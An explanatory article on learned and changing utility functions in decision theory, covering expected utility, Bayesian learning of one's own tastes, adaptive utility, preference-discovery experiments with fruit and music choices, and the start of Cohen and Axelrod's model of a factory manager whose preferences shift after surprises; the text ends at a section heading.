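# Learned utility functions in agents: how an agent can find out what it values, and what happens when those values change

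## Fixed and learned utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome of a decision, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent wants more. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will happen, usually treats utility as fixed, meaning that the agent knows its utility function and the function stays the same throughout the problem. The agent's only uncertainty is about the world, such as the weather or the stock market.

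An agent with a learned utility function does not know for certain what it should value. It has an estimate, or probabilities over several candidate utility functions, and revises them as evidence comes in. People are in this position when they order an unfamiliar dish or start a new career. Some artificial agents are designed this way because their builders could not fully specify what the agent should pursue.

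### Expected utility

The standard advice for choosing under uncertainty is to take the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller choosing a holiday who likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. Her ranking does not show how far apart the three are. We can measure this by offering her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery ticket that sends her to Cardiff with some probability and to Amsterdam otherwise, and varying the probability until she no longer minds which she gets. Suppose she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, the ticket has an expected utility of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, so Bangkok also has a utility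 of 3/4. She should therefore choose Bangkok over a ticket with only a 0.6 chance of Cardiff.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok becomes 4. This replaces every number u with 4u + 1 and leaves every choice the same. For this reason, her 3/4 can't be used to compare her with anyone else. Two travellers could make identical choices even if one's scale runs from living hell to a dream come true and the other's from bad to quite bad.

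In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that numbers of this kind exist for anyone whose preferences between lotteries meet four conditions:

- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
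- Independence: if she mixes two lotteries with the same third one in the same proportion, her preference between them stays as it was.

Someone who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, which is unique except for its zero point and unit.

The theorem starts from an agent's preferences and doesn't explain where they came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the objection that expected utility theory lacks the concepts to describe an agent's reasons. For example, a traveller who likes Cardiff for the rugby and one who likes it because her sister lives there can have the same utility function over the three cities, and the difference between them shows only when the sister moves away.

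Buchak notes in *Decision Theory* that people may not be able to discover their precise utilities by introspection, but that von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to recover an agent's whole utility function from her choices between pairs of lotteries. An observer or the agent herself can do this, so the advice to maximise expected utility makes sense even for someone who doesn't know her own utility function.

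Lottery tickets can reveal the numbers behind an agent's preferences, but the agent must already have those preferences. A traveller who has never been to Bangkok may not know whether she would enjoy it. Her choices between lottery tickets will still produce a number, say 0.6, but that number combines how much she would enjoy the city under each possibility with how likely she thinks each possibility is. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, objects that classical theory doesn't allow for this uncertainty about enjoyment, because it assumes that an outcome, once it arrives, has exactly the utility the agent expected. He quotes the economist Herbert Simon on the organism that "does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese".

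Buchak distinguishes the view that preferences define utility from the view that they merely help us discover it. If preferences define utility, it is hard to see what an agent with settled preferences could still learn about her utility. If they help us discover it, utility is something real, such as strength of desire, and she can be wrong about it. A theory of learned utility does not have to settle this philosophical dispute in general, but it does need something that the estimate can be right or wrong about, such as the agent's later enjoyment, another person's wishes or a designer's intention.

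### Utility, reward and value

Writers on AI often don't distinguish utility functions from several other functions. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, lists value functions, loss functions and reward functions as equivalents of utility functions. This imprecision does little harm when a system has one fixed objective, but it does more harm when the question is whether an agent's utility has changed.

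The terms come from reinforcement learning, a way of training programs in which the program tries actions and receives a numerical score, the reward, after each step. The reward function is the scoring rule. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, spell out the usual assumption about how it relates to utility: the utility of a whole sequence of states s and actions a is the sum of the rewards along the way,

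U(s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …) = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + …

A reward function is restricted because the reward at each step depends only on the present state and action. Anything in the past that matters must therefore be recorded in the present state. For example, handing over ten pounds is good if the agent promised it last week, but a reward function can reflect this only if the state includes a record of the promise. A utility function over whole sequences of states and actions doesn't have this restriction.

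The value function of reinforcement learning is a forecast. It gives, for each state, the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it continues to act in a certain way. In chess, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for anything else, the value of a position is the probability of winning from it. A program's value estimates shift all through training while the reward function stays exactly as it was, so a program that comes to rate its bishops more highly has changed its mind about how to win and still wants only to win. (Some decision theorists, Houlding among them, use "value function" for something else again, a bare ranking of outcomes with no information about the distances between them.)

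Designers also use a reward function to shape an agent's behaviour, but the trained agent may end up pursuing something else, because behaviour that earned reward in training may serve a different goal elsewhere. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find that researchers use "reward" to mean the intrinsic desirability of a state, a biological learning signal, the usefulness of a state as a means, or a way of specifying goals. A report that an agent "learned a new reward" could mean any of these.

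### Learning by Bayes' rule

The usual model of learning is Bayesian updating, and it works for utilities as it does for anything else. The traveller in the earlier example, who has never seen Bangkok, thinks it equally likely that the city would suit her well, with a utility of 0.9, or badly, with a utility of 0.3. (Amsterdam is at 0 and Cardiff at 1 in both cases, so the two numbers share a scale.) Her expected utility for Bangkok is therefore 0.6. A friend with similar tastes comes back from a visit. The traveller thinks the friend would be enthusiastic with probability 0.8 if Bangkok would suit the traveller, and 0.4 if it would not.

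The friend is enthusiastic. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. It then rescales these to 2/3 and 1/3 so that they add up to one. Her expected utility for Bangkok rises to 0.7. Before the conversation she would have preferred a ticket with a 0.65 chance of Cardiff, and now she prefers Bangkok, although her tastes haven't changed.

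If the friend had come back unimpressed, the same calculation would have lowered her probability from 1/2 to 1/4. She expected enthusiasm with probability 0.6, so the average of her two possible new probabilities equals her starting one, 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 1/2. She can expect to learn something, but she cannot expect her probability to rise or fall on average. Houlding reports an argument by the statistician Michael Goldstein that rational beliefs must have this property. A related result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to I. J. Good, is that an agent who maximises expected utility and updates in this way will always look at free evidence that may bear on its decision. This result takes the utility function as given, and it is less clear whether it still holds when the evidence is about the utility function itself.

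Bayes' rule cannot correct a list of hypotheses that omits the true one. Suppose Bangkok's true utility for the traveller is 0.1. She gave that value a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by anything leaves zero. More reports will make her more confident in 0.3 or 0.9, but never in 0.1. This kind of error in the assumptions behind the learning is called misspecification.

### Unknown, time-dependent and changing utility

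The traveller's utility function was constant and she did not know it. Two other situations look similar from outside.

In one of them the agent follows a fixed rule whose payoffs depend on the clock. Horvitz and Rutledge (1991), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, describe Protos, an experimental program for reasoning under time pressure, which they tried on simplified medical emergencies. A patient has trouble breathing. He has either a life-threatening condition that calls for dangerous ventilation therapy or a minor reaction that usually passes with little treatment. Protos can go on calculating to narrow down the probability of the serious condition, but a seriously ill patient gets worse while it calculates. So the utility of treating him falls with delay according to a formula, for instance

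u(t) = u(t₀)e^(−kt)

where t₀ is the moment the emergency began and k sets the speed of the loss. To get such numbers, Horvitz and Rutledge would ask a decision maker to imagine himself as the patient, and to name the risk of instant, painless death he would accept in exchange for a chance to be rid of the illness at once. They measured the cost of each second's delay in micromorts, one-in-a-million chances of death.

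The decay affects both when to act and which action is best. Suppose treating a seriously ill patient gains 0.6 in utility over not treating him, and treating someone with the minor reaction loses 0.2. Treatment is then better when the probability of serious illness is above 1/4. If delay reduces the gain to 0.2, the threshold rises to 1/2. In one run, Protos stopped calculating after 20 seconds and recommended against the invasive treatment. When Horvitz and Rutledge made delay less harmful, it calculated for 40 seconds before making the same recommendation.

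The utility function stayed the same during those seconds, because the rule that treatment at 40 seconds is worth less than treatment at 10 seconds held at both times. Protos represented uncertainty about the disease but not about this rule. It adjusted the rate of decay to the patient's age, heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen, again using set formulas. Horvitz and Rutledge saw that this was a modest start, and that working out what a particular patient wants is, in general, itself a problem of diagnosis under uncertainty. A version of Protos that inferred what each patient wants would be learning an unknown utility, like the traveller.

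Finally, the utility function itself may change. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, in *Preference Change*, observe that most models of rational action let preferences change only when beliefs do. They argue that preferences can also change when an agent discovers a possibility it had not foreseen, or with no measurable change in belief. Houlding reviews several attempts to plan for such changes. In the simplest, due to Hans Witsenhausen, the agent acts at each step as if its present preferences will last forever, then reassesses at the next step. It therefore doesn't have to predict its future preferences, but it may make early commitments that are hard to undo.

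In principle, we can distinguish the three situations by comparing how the agent ranks whole courses of events today and next year. If its utility function depends on time but is otherwise fixed, the two rankings agree. If the agent has been learning about a constant utility function, the rankings may differ, but the difference would disappear if today's agent had next year's information. If the utility function has changed, the difference would remain even with that information.

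Often the same behaviour could come from an agent learning what it already values or from its values changing. In practice, nobody can give the agent next year's information now to find out which. Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot founded the theory of adaptive utility, in which people learn their own tastes from experience. They explained fashions as buyers revising their beliefs about what they like. Houlding thinks it more likely that the tastes themselves change, but sales figures would look much the same in both cases.

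### One function over whole histories

The distinction between fixed and learned utility functions can be unclear in theory as well. Suppose a woman likes loud concerts until she is thirty and quiet evenings afterwards. We can score her whole life by counting the years before thirty that include concerts and the years after thirty that include quiet evenings. This count is a single utility function over whole lives, and it never changes. It has the same form as the rule in Protos, with her thirtieth birthday in place of the seconds of delay. If the birth of a child changed her tastes, that event would replace the birthday.

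A fixed utility function can describe any pattern of changing wants if there is no limit on how complicated it can be. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the extreme case of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. How much she likes each fruit could explain her purchases, but so could a degenerate utility function that gives a score of one to exactly that sequence. The second explanation is useless for predicting what she will buy tomorrow.

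Rewriting changing wants as one fixed utility function over whole histories brings the agent back under expected utility theory, because its preferences over those histories are constant. An agent that actually acts on such a function, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, is dynamically consistent, meaning that it will not abandon a plan halfway because its tastes have changed. Writing the function down also requires stating how a year of concerts trades off against a year of quiet evenings, which talk of "changing tastes" leaves vague.

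But the freedom that makes the rewriting possible also makes it uninformative. Decision theorists know this problem from a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When a 66% chance of $2,400 is removed from both options, many of the same people prefer the gamble, which violates the independence condition. One common reply is that winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 is a different and worse outcome than ordinarily winning nothing, so the preferences don't conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the worry that redescribing outcomes in this way would make any preferences consistent with the theory. Some philosophers respond by limiting which differences between outcomes may count. Others accept the point and treat expected utility as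 a way of organising a description of someone's desires, not as a standard that person could fail to meet.

The second response offers little help to an agent that has to make a decision, because many functions over histories are available and they rank the options differently. Suppose a jazz lover is considering a move to a city where she knows she would come to love opera instead. By her present tastes, staying scores 6 and moving scores 2. By the tastes she would acquire, staying scores 1 and moving scores 9. A function that scores each life by the tastes she has while living it gives 6 for staying and 9 for moving, so she should go. A function that scores both lives by her present tastes gives 6 for staying and 2 for moving, so she should stay. Both functions are fixed, and both meet all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The first also compares a 6 on one scale with a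 9 on another, and the theorem provides no common scale for two sets of tastes in one person, just as it provides none for two people. An observer who already knows which life the jazz lover chose can write down a function that fits it, but she still has to choose, and the rewriting gives her no reason to prefer one function to the other.

### Three questions to ask of any case

The traveller's evidence about the utility function was a friend's report. Other agents use their own enjoyment, a person's commands or a collection of training examples. Each of these is evidence about utility only if some assumption holds, such as that the friend has similar tastes, and that assumption may be false.

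An agent may be able to influence the evidence it uses to learn what it values. A traveller, for example, can choose which friend to ask about a city. Asking the best-informed friend is sensible. But if she asks the one who praises every city he visits, and treats his praise as impartial, her choice of friend has already determined her conclusion.

As long as a traveler's tastes are constant, good reports should on average bring her estimate of them closer to the truth. If the trip itself would change her tastes, the reports she gathered before leaving will describe tastes she no longer has when she comes home.

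## A shopper learning her own tastes by trying things

In 1975, Cyert and DeGroot introduced adaptive utility, their theory of how people learn their own tastes. Houlding explains the theory with a shopper who has to buy either an apple or a banana for lunch. She has eaten many apples but never a banana. She can look at the banana, smell it and ask her friends about it, but she can't taste it before paying for it.

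The theory writes the utility of a reward r as u(r|θ). The Greek letter θ stands for whatever it is about the shopper that settles what she likes, which Houlding calls her state of mind. Each possible value of θ comes with a complete utility function of the ordinary kind. She gives each value a probability and scores a reward by its average utility:

E[u(r|θ)] = P(θ₁)u(r|θ₁) + P(θ₂)u(r|θ₂) + …

She then picks the option with the highest average. As she learns, her probabilities change, and so do the averages, but θ stays the same. Houlding assumes she can't control θ, so she can't decide to prefer bananas.

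Being unsure of θ is different from being unsure about the goods. Houlding discusses Erdem and Keane's analysis of three years of detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. A model in which buyers try unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them fitted the purchases slightly better than one in which buyers always take whatever looks best at the time. Buyers in the learning model are unsure of facts about the product, such as whether a detergent stops colours fading, whereas Houlding's shopper could know every fact about bananas and still not know whether she would like one.

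### Trying the banana first

Suppose an apple has a utility of 0.6. A banana has a utility of 0.9 if the shopper likes bananas and 0.1 if she doesn't, and she thinks the two are equally likely. The banana's expected utility is 0.5, so if she will only ever buy one piece of fruit, she should buy the apple.

Now suppose she will buy fruit twice. Two apples give her 1.2. If she starts with a banana, she expects 0.5 from it and learns whether she likes bananas. If she does, she buys another, which gives her 0.9. If she doesn't, she buys an apple, which gives her 0.6. The second purchase therefore gives her 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75 on average. That brings the expected total to 1.25, so she should start with the banana even though she expects to enjoy it less than an apple.

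Trying the banana lowers her expected utility by 0.1 today and raises that of each later purchase by 0.15. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe early exploration in these terms, as an investment whose return is information. When more purchases remain, trying the banana is worthwhile even at a lower probability that she will like it. In Houlding's version of the example, an apple is worth 1 and a banana either 0 or 2, and she should try the banana if the probability of disliking it is below n/(n + 1), where n is the number of purchases. With ten purchases ahead, she should try it even if she is 90% sure she won't like it. If she tries it at all, she should do so at the start, because the information would have fewer uses later.

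This reasoning depends on her taste staying put. Suppose that between the two purchases there is a probability q that a fresh coin toss decides whether she likes bananas. If she enjoyed the first one, she will enjoy the second with probability 1 − q/2, so its expected utility is 0.9 − 0.4q. If she disliked the first one, she should still buy an apple. The total for starting with the banana is then

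0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.4q) + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.25 − 0.2q

which beats two apples only if q is below 0.25. Above that, what she learns today is too likely to be out of date tomorrow.

She may also learn less from one bite than the example assumes. Cyert and DeGroot suggest that a person may notice only whether she enjoyed something more or less than she expected. Suppose a banana's utility could be 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9, all equally likely, so that she expects 0.5. If the banana is better than expected, only 0.7 and 0.9 remain, and she expects 0.8 from the next one. If that one is also better than expected, she learns that the utility is 0.9, and if it is worse, 0.7. The first surprise changed her estimate but not her utility function, unlike the surprises in the next section, which change the utility itself.

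Houlding adds that the evidence may be noisy, for instance if the banana was under-ripe. Suppose the shopper's impression of a single banana is right 80% of the time. With two purchases, starting with the banana has an expected utility of 1.17, and she should stick to apples. With three purchases, it has an expected utility of about 1.86, compared with 1.8 for apples, so trying the banana is worthwhile again.

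The shopper can choose whether to get this evidence but not what it will show, and like the traveller waiting for her friend's report, she can't expect it to raise or lower her probability on average. This would not hold for an acquired taste. If people come to like coffee by drinking it, drinking it both reveals θ and changes it, which Houlding's theory rules out.

### What information about taste is worth

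I. J. Good showed that free evidence is always worth looking at. This also holds for evidence about one's own tastes, as long as θ is constant and looking doesn't change it. Houlding measures the value of information by how much it raises the expected utility of the shopper's best choice. If a stallholder offers her a free taste before a single purchase, her expected utility rises from 0.6 to 0.75, so the taste is worth 0.15. The expected value of information can't be negative, because she could ignore what she learned and buy the apple anyway.

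Uncertainty about her tastes also affects how much she should care about ordinary facts. Suppose she must pick one of two closed boxes. One contains a prize she would value at 1 and the other a prize she would value at 0. If she knows which prize she prefers, a tip about which prize is in which box raises her expected utility from 0.5 to 1. If she thinks she is equally likely to prefer either prize, the same tip leaves her expected utility at 0.5.

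Facts can become less useful as people learn their own tastes. In Houlding's example, the shopper either values both prizes at 1 or values one at 2 and the other at 0. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the tip is worth 0.5. As she becomes surer that she values the prizes equally, the tip's value falls towards zero, because she has less reason to care which box she opens.

The best plan quickly becomes hard to compute as the number of unfamiliar fruits grows. The standard method starts from the last purchase, finds the best choice for everything she might know by then, and works backwards to the first. She might know that she likes a fruit, know that she dislikes it, or not know yet, so ten unfamiliar fruits give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Houlding calls this amount of calculation the greatest obstacle to using the theory on real problems. He shows that combining some convenient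 forms of utility function with bell-shaped probability distributions avoids much of it, but many realistic preferences don't have those forms.

### A common scale for possible tastes

Averaging over θ means adding up numbers from different utility functions. Each function has an arbitrary zero point and unit, so we can triple all its numbers without changing the choices it implies. Suppose we do this to the function for the shopper who likes bananas. Her apple now has a utility of 1.8 and her banana 2.7. The function for the shopper who dislikes them still gives 0.6 and 0.1. The averages are now 1.2 for the apple and 1.4 for the banana, so she should now buy the banana even if it is her only purchase, although neither of her possible tastes has changed.

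The original numbers avoided this problem because an apple was assumed to be worth 0.6 to her, in the same units, whether or not she likes bananas. Houlding calls utility functions commensurable when they have been scaled so that comparisons between them are meaningful. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier achieved this by assuming that every possible utility function has the same best outcome and the same worst outcome, and setting these at 1 and 0. Houlding objects that a shopper may be unsure which fruit is best.

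In his own method, she compares pairs, each made up of an outcome and a state of mind. The best pair gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. She uses lotteries to place the other pairs between them, as the traveller did to place Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff.

He illustrates this with a patient choosing between treatments. Each treatment has a score s for side effects and a score t for speed of recovery, both between 0 and 1, where higher is better. The patient has never had this illness and doesn't know how much she will mind side effects or a slow recovery. In state of mind θ₁ she cares only about recovering quickly, so her utility is t. In θ₂ she cares about both equally, so her utility is some rescaled version of 0.5s + 0.5t.

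The patient judges that the best pair is a perfect result (s = t = 1) in θ₁, and the worst pair is the worst result (s = t = 0), also in θ₁. She then considers θ₂. A perfect result in that state seems to her as good as a 0.7 chance of the best pair and a 0.3 chance of the worst. The worst result in θ₂ seems as good as a 0.2 chance of the best pair. So her utility in θ₂ must run from 0.2 to 0.7, which gives

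u(s, t|θ₂) = 0.5 × (0.5s + 0.5t) + 0.2

(Houlding prints 0.4 and 0.3 in place of 0.5 and 0.2, which doesn't fit the patient's second answer.)

The scaling can change which treatment scores higher. Suppose one treatment is fast but unpleasant, with s = 0.1 and t = 0.8, and another is slower and gentler, with s = 0.9 and t = 0.6. The patient thinks her two states of mind are equally likely. The gentle treatment scores higher without the rescaling, 0.675 to 0.625, but the fast one scores higher with it, 0.6125 to 0.5875, because the rescaling reduces how much is at stake for her in θ₂.

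Nobody could offer the patient these lotteries, since they would have to hand out states of mind as prizes. Houlding accepts this, and also that a patient who could compare every pair would already know her preferences, which would defeat much of the purpose of the theory. His method needs only two answers for each possible utility function, but those answers matter a great deal, and experience can't correct them. The patient may learn from her illness which state of mind is hers, but not how a perfect result in that state compares with a perfect result in the other, because she will only ever be in one of them.

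Houlding also defines "trial aversion", by analogy with risk aversion. He numbers the shopper's possible states of mind 1 (prefers apples), 2 (indifferent) and 3 (prefers bananas). She thinks them equally likely, so her average state of mind is indifference. Suppose an apple is worth 1, and a banana would be worth about 0.3, 1 or 1.4 in the three states. The banana's average is 0.9, so she should avoid it even though her average state of mind is indifference, and Houlding calls her trial averse. But this definition depends on the numbers 1, 2 and 3, which are only labels, and different labels could give a different "average" state of mind. The shopper avoids the banana because it could disappoint her by more than it could please her, and the average utility already takes that into account.

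### Information that arrives anyway

The shopper in the earlier example started with the banana because that was the only way to find out about bananas. Cyert and DeGroot made the stronger claim that the prospect of receiving information about θ should change the decision maker's first choice even when the information will be the same whatever she does first. Houlding thinks this is a mistake.

Suppose a colleague is bringing bananas to the office this afternoon, and the shopper will taste one whatever she buys for lunch. Tomorrow's purchase is then worth 0.75 either way. Buying an apple today gives a total of 1.35 and buying a banana gives 1.25, so she should buy the apple, just as she would if today's lunch were her only purchase. Houlding compares Cyert and DeGroot's claim to saying that a person can expect her future beliefs to differ, on average, from her present ones.

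His correction works when today's purchase leaves tomorrow's options unchanged, but not in general. Suppose the shop offers two apples today, one for each lunch, at a discount worth an extra 0.1 to her, for a total of 1.3. If no colleague is coming, she should take the offer, since the best she can do otherwise is 1.25. If the colleague is coming, she should turn it down, buy one apple and wait, which is worth 1.35. Here, information that she will get in any case changes her first choice, because taking the offer would stop her from using it.

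### The Allais paradox and fashions

Cyert and DeGroot also thought that adaptive utility could explain some puzzling behaviour, such as the Allais paradox, in which many people's answers to two questions about gambles violate the independence condition. They argued that such paradoxes arise because the classical theory leaves out learning about preferences.

Houlding replies that nothing happens between the two questions that could teach a person her tastes, so she would have to learn them simply from being offered the lotteries. Cyert and DeGroot accepted something like this in another example, where a house seller gets an offer at her asking price and the offer itself changes her willingness to sell at that price. Houlding thinks it more likely that people in Allais's experiment don't see how their answers conflict with the conditions for expected utility.

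Some evidence suggests that learning plays a part later on. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, cite an experiment by van de Kuilen and Wakker in which people repeated choices of this kind. Their violations became less common only when they saw the results of their choices. Learning from results can't explain the answers people give before they have seen any, and the results may teach them about probabilities as much as about their tastes.

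Cyert and DeGroot attribute fashions to learning, while Houlding attributes them to changing tastes. The banana example suggests a way to test these explanations. A shopper with constant tastes who has learned for certain that she dislikes bananas will not go back to them while she can buy apples. So if buyers drop a style after wearing it for years and take it up again a decade later, learning about a constant θ is a poor explanation.

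### Inferring uncertainty from choices

Houlding starts with a list of possible utility functions and a probability for each, but an observer sees only what the shopper buys. Two theoretical papers are about what her choices would have to look like for an observer to conclude that she is learning her tastes by consuming things.

In *Preference discovery and experimentation*, Cooke (2017) studies choices between pairs, each made up of something to consume today and a menu of options for tomorrow. His example is Alice, who knows how she feels about buses but has never used Uber, the ride-hailing service. If she takes the bus today, she doesn't mind committing to the bus for tomorrow, for instance by buying a monthly pass. If she tries Uber today, she would rather keep both options open, in case she likes it. She may also want to keep both open after trying Lyft, a similar service, if she thinks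 her taste for Lyft is related to her taste for Uber.

Suppose Alice expects to start a new job tomorrow and walk to it. Today she takes the bus to her old job. During the day she hears that she will stay there for a few more weeks, and she takes an Uber home. In Cooke's model she still expects to prefer the bus, though an observer might think her preferences had reversed. Trying Uber has become worthwhile because she can now use what she learns on later commutes. The shopper switched from apple to banana for the same reason when one purchase became two.

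Cooke proves that if choices between such pairs meet certain conditions, an observer can work out both the set of utility functions the agent considers possible and how she expects to learn which is hers. An observer could therefore, in principle, infer from choices the list that Houlding assumed. But the proof gives every possible utility function the same best and worst alternatives, an assumption of Boutilier's that Houlding wanted to avoid.

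In Cooke's model, one ride tells Alice exactly how much utility Uber gives her. In *Learning the Krepsian State*, Piermont, Takeoka and Teper (2016) assume that an agent learns only how the things she has consumed rank against each other, so she has to try both a Mac and a PC to learn which she prefers. Trying both also tells her something about her taste in phones if her tastes in laptops and phones are correlated. Their model covers a sequence of purchases, while Cooke's has a single round of learning. They show how an observer could use the menus she wants to keep open to infer what she expects to learn at each stage.

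Both models assume the agent's tastes are constant, so an observer can't use either to distinguish learning from a change of taste.

### Fifty choices of music

Economists ran a laboratory experiment on how people learn their tastes, with 140 subjects, mostly university students. In each of 50 rounds, subjects picked one of four styles of music, listened to a random one-minute sample, and rated the experience out of ten. For 68 of them the styles were familiar: pop/rock, classical, rap/R&B and jazz/blues. The other 72 chose between traditional music from Africa, America, Asia and Europe, which they were unlikely to have heard before and so had more to learn about. To encourage honest ratings, the experimenters gave each subject a recording of ten of the tracks they had heard, chosen using the ratings.

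Subjects in both groups sampled widely for about the first 12 rounds and then narrowed their choices. The experimenters measured this by squaring the share of rounds a subject spent on each style and adding up the squares, which gives 0.25 for an even split and 1 for choosing the same style every time. Between rounds 1–12 and rounds 13–25, the average rose from 0.42 to 0.54 with familiar music and from 0.29 to 0.37 with unfamiliar music. It then stayed about the same in both groups. According to the best-fitting model, subjects chose a style other than the one they expected to enjoy most 44.7% of the time with familiar music and 61.5% with unfamiliar music.

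This is roughly what adaptive utility predicts, since people who know less about their tastes have more reason to explore. But much of the exploring was random, especially with unfamiliar music. Among subjects with familiar music, those who explored more enjoyed the session more overall, because variety kept them from getting tired of one style. With unfamiliar music, those who explored more didn't enjoy the session more, because they spent too many rounds on styles they didn't like.

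The ratings also fell between the first 12 rounds and the last 25, from an average of 5.66 to 5.47 for familiar music and from 5.07 to 4.72 for unfamiliar music, even though subjects had more experience to guide them by then. The experimenters attribute this to satiation, which makes the subjects' evidence harder to interpret. Someone who gives African music a 7 in round 5 and a 5 in round 40 may have been lucky with the early samples, or may have heard enough of it for one day. The experimenters' model separates the two explanations by assuming a constant underlying taste for each style and subtracting an amount for repeated listening. But people also often come to appreciate a kind of music by listening to it.

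### Tastes that people never discover

A shopper who follows the theory perfectly may still never find out that she likes bananas. In the earlier example, an apple is worth 0.6 to her and a banana is worth either 0.9 or 0.1. If she thinks there is only a 5% chance that she would like bananas, trying one lowers her expected utility today by 0.46 and raises it by 0.015 for each later purchase, so she needs at least 31 later purchases to make up for it. If she also cares 5% less about each purchase than about the one before, all her future purchases together count for at most 19 purchases today. The gain is then at most 0.285, so she should never try a banana, even though one in twenty shoppers like her would love them if her 5% is accurate.

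Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018), in *Preference Discovery*, build a general theory on this point. Their agent has constant tastes, never forgets what she has learned, and knows at once how much utility each good gave her. They deliberately make learning easy, so any failure to learn would be worse in real life. Crucially, they assume she must consume a minimum amount of a good, a "nibble", to find out whether she likes it. If an atom of banana were enough, trying it would cost almost nothing, and she would eventually try everything. Because a nibble uses up money she could have spent on something she knows she likes, she leaves some goods untried.

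Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025) argue in *A Theory of Preference Discovery* that people are less likely to discover a taste if they are impatient, averse to risk, poor or short-lived. The goods they miss tend to be rare, expensive, available only in large quantities, or unattractive at first sight compared with the alternatives. An agent switches between goods while she is learning, then settles into stable choices. She may settle on the wrong goods, and the resulting loss of utility may never shrink to zero. So an economist who sees someone buy apples every day for years can't conclude that she prefers them to bananas.

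Delaney and colleagues tested most of these predictions in an online experiment with 646 subjects, using ten fictitious fruits and bread. Each unit of bread earned 65 points, and a thousand points were worth a dollar. The true value of each fruit was a random number between 50 and 80, different for each subject. Subjects saw only a starting guess, which could be off by as much as 25 points in some groups and 49 in others, until they bought one unit of the fruit and learned its true value. They had 10 or 20 rounds and could buy three or six units per round, and each fruit was on sale in a quarter or half of the rounds.

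Even with 20 rounds, subjects tried only about 87% of the goods on average. Only half of the subjects tried everything, compared with 16% of those who had 10 rounds. As the theory predicts, subjects were more likely to try a fruit if it was often on sale, if the starting guess of its value was high, or if they had more to spend. They also tried fewer new fruits as the rounds went on, and 256 of the 299 subjects with 20 rounds tried nothing new in the last three.

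The subjects were not consistently far-sighted, however. Those with 20 rounds had more to gain from early exploration than those with 10, yet they tried fewer of the available goods in the first round. By round 10, they had tried more.

About a third of the subjects with 20 rounds tried every fruit that looked better than bread but missed at least one that really was better. Someone who only buys what looks best would never find the fruit they missed. A far-sighted subject would also have tried some fruits that looked slightly worse than bread. The share falls to 12% if we count only subjects who had tried all of those too.

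In the last of the 20 rounds, subjects earned 95.4% of what they could have earned by choosing according to the true values. Part of the 4.6% shortfall came from mistakes rather than undiscovered fruits. In 21% of all choices in the experiment, a subject bought a fruit she had already tried when one she knew to be better was on sale.

Delaney and colleagues also predicted that people would become too pessimistic about what they haven't tried. If a guess is too high, the subject buys the fruit and finds out, but if it is too low, she doesn't buy the fruit and the guess stays wrong. The guesses were correct on average at the start, but by round 20 those for untried fruits were about 15 points too low. However, the software displayed these guesses, and subjects may not have taken them at face value. A shopper who knows that most fruits are worth around 65 points should suspect that a guess of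 30 is too low and raise it before deciding. If her probabilities were accurate to begin with and she updates them by Bayes' rule, she won't be too pessimistic on average about the things she leaves untried.

The subjects were learning numbers that the experimenters had assigned, so the experiment provides evidence about how people decide what to try but little about how well they can judge their own enjoyment. Delaney and colleagues expect learning to go worse with houses, jobs and life partners, where even the smallest meaningful trial is a large commitment, and worse still with things like donations to charity, where someone may not be able to tell how much a purchase was worth to her even after making it.

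## A factory manager whose utility changes after surprises

The shopper was learning about fixed tastes. In *Coping with Complexity*, Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod (1984) describe a factory manager whose tastes change, and argue that the change can make her better at her job. *Problematic Situations, Preference Change, and Negotiations* (Strohmaier 2018) sets out their model step by step.

Each month the manager divides a fixed number of labour hours between running the machines and maintaining them. If she spends x hours on production, output is

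y = −x² + bx + c

so too many hours of production, and too few of maintenance, reduce output. The constant c is negative and stands for goods that someone steals. The manager doesn't know about the theft. She believes that output is −x² + b̂x, where b̂ is her estimate of b, and after each month she sets the estimate to whatever would explain that month's result:

b̂ₜ = yₜ/xₜ + xₜ

Her utility is output plus a weight w on the production hours themselves, U = y + wx. The weight starts at zero, so at first she cares only about output. Her surprise D is the utility she got minus the utility she expected. The term wx is the same in both, so D is just actual output minus expected output. From the second month on, surprise changes the weight:

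wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + ((xₜ − xₜ₋₁)/|xₜ|) × (Dₜ/xₜ)

The manager comes to like production hours more if she raised them and did better than expected, or cut them and did worse. She comes to like them less if the surprise went the other way. She then chooses the hours that maximise her expected utility, xₜ₊₁ = (b̂ₜ + wₜ₊₁)/2. Cohen and Axelrod compare her with a manager who updates b̂ in the same way but keeps w at zero.

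### Working through the numbers

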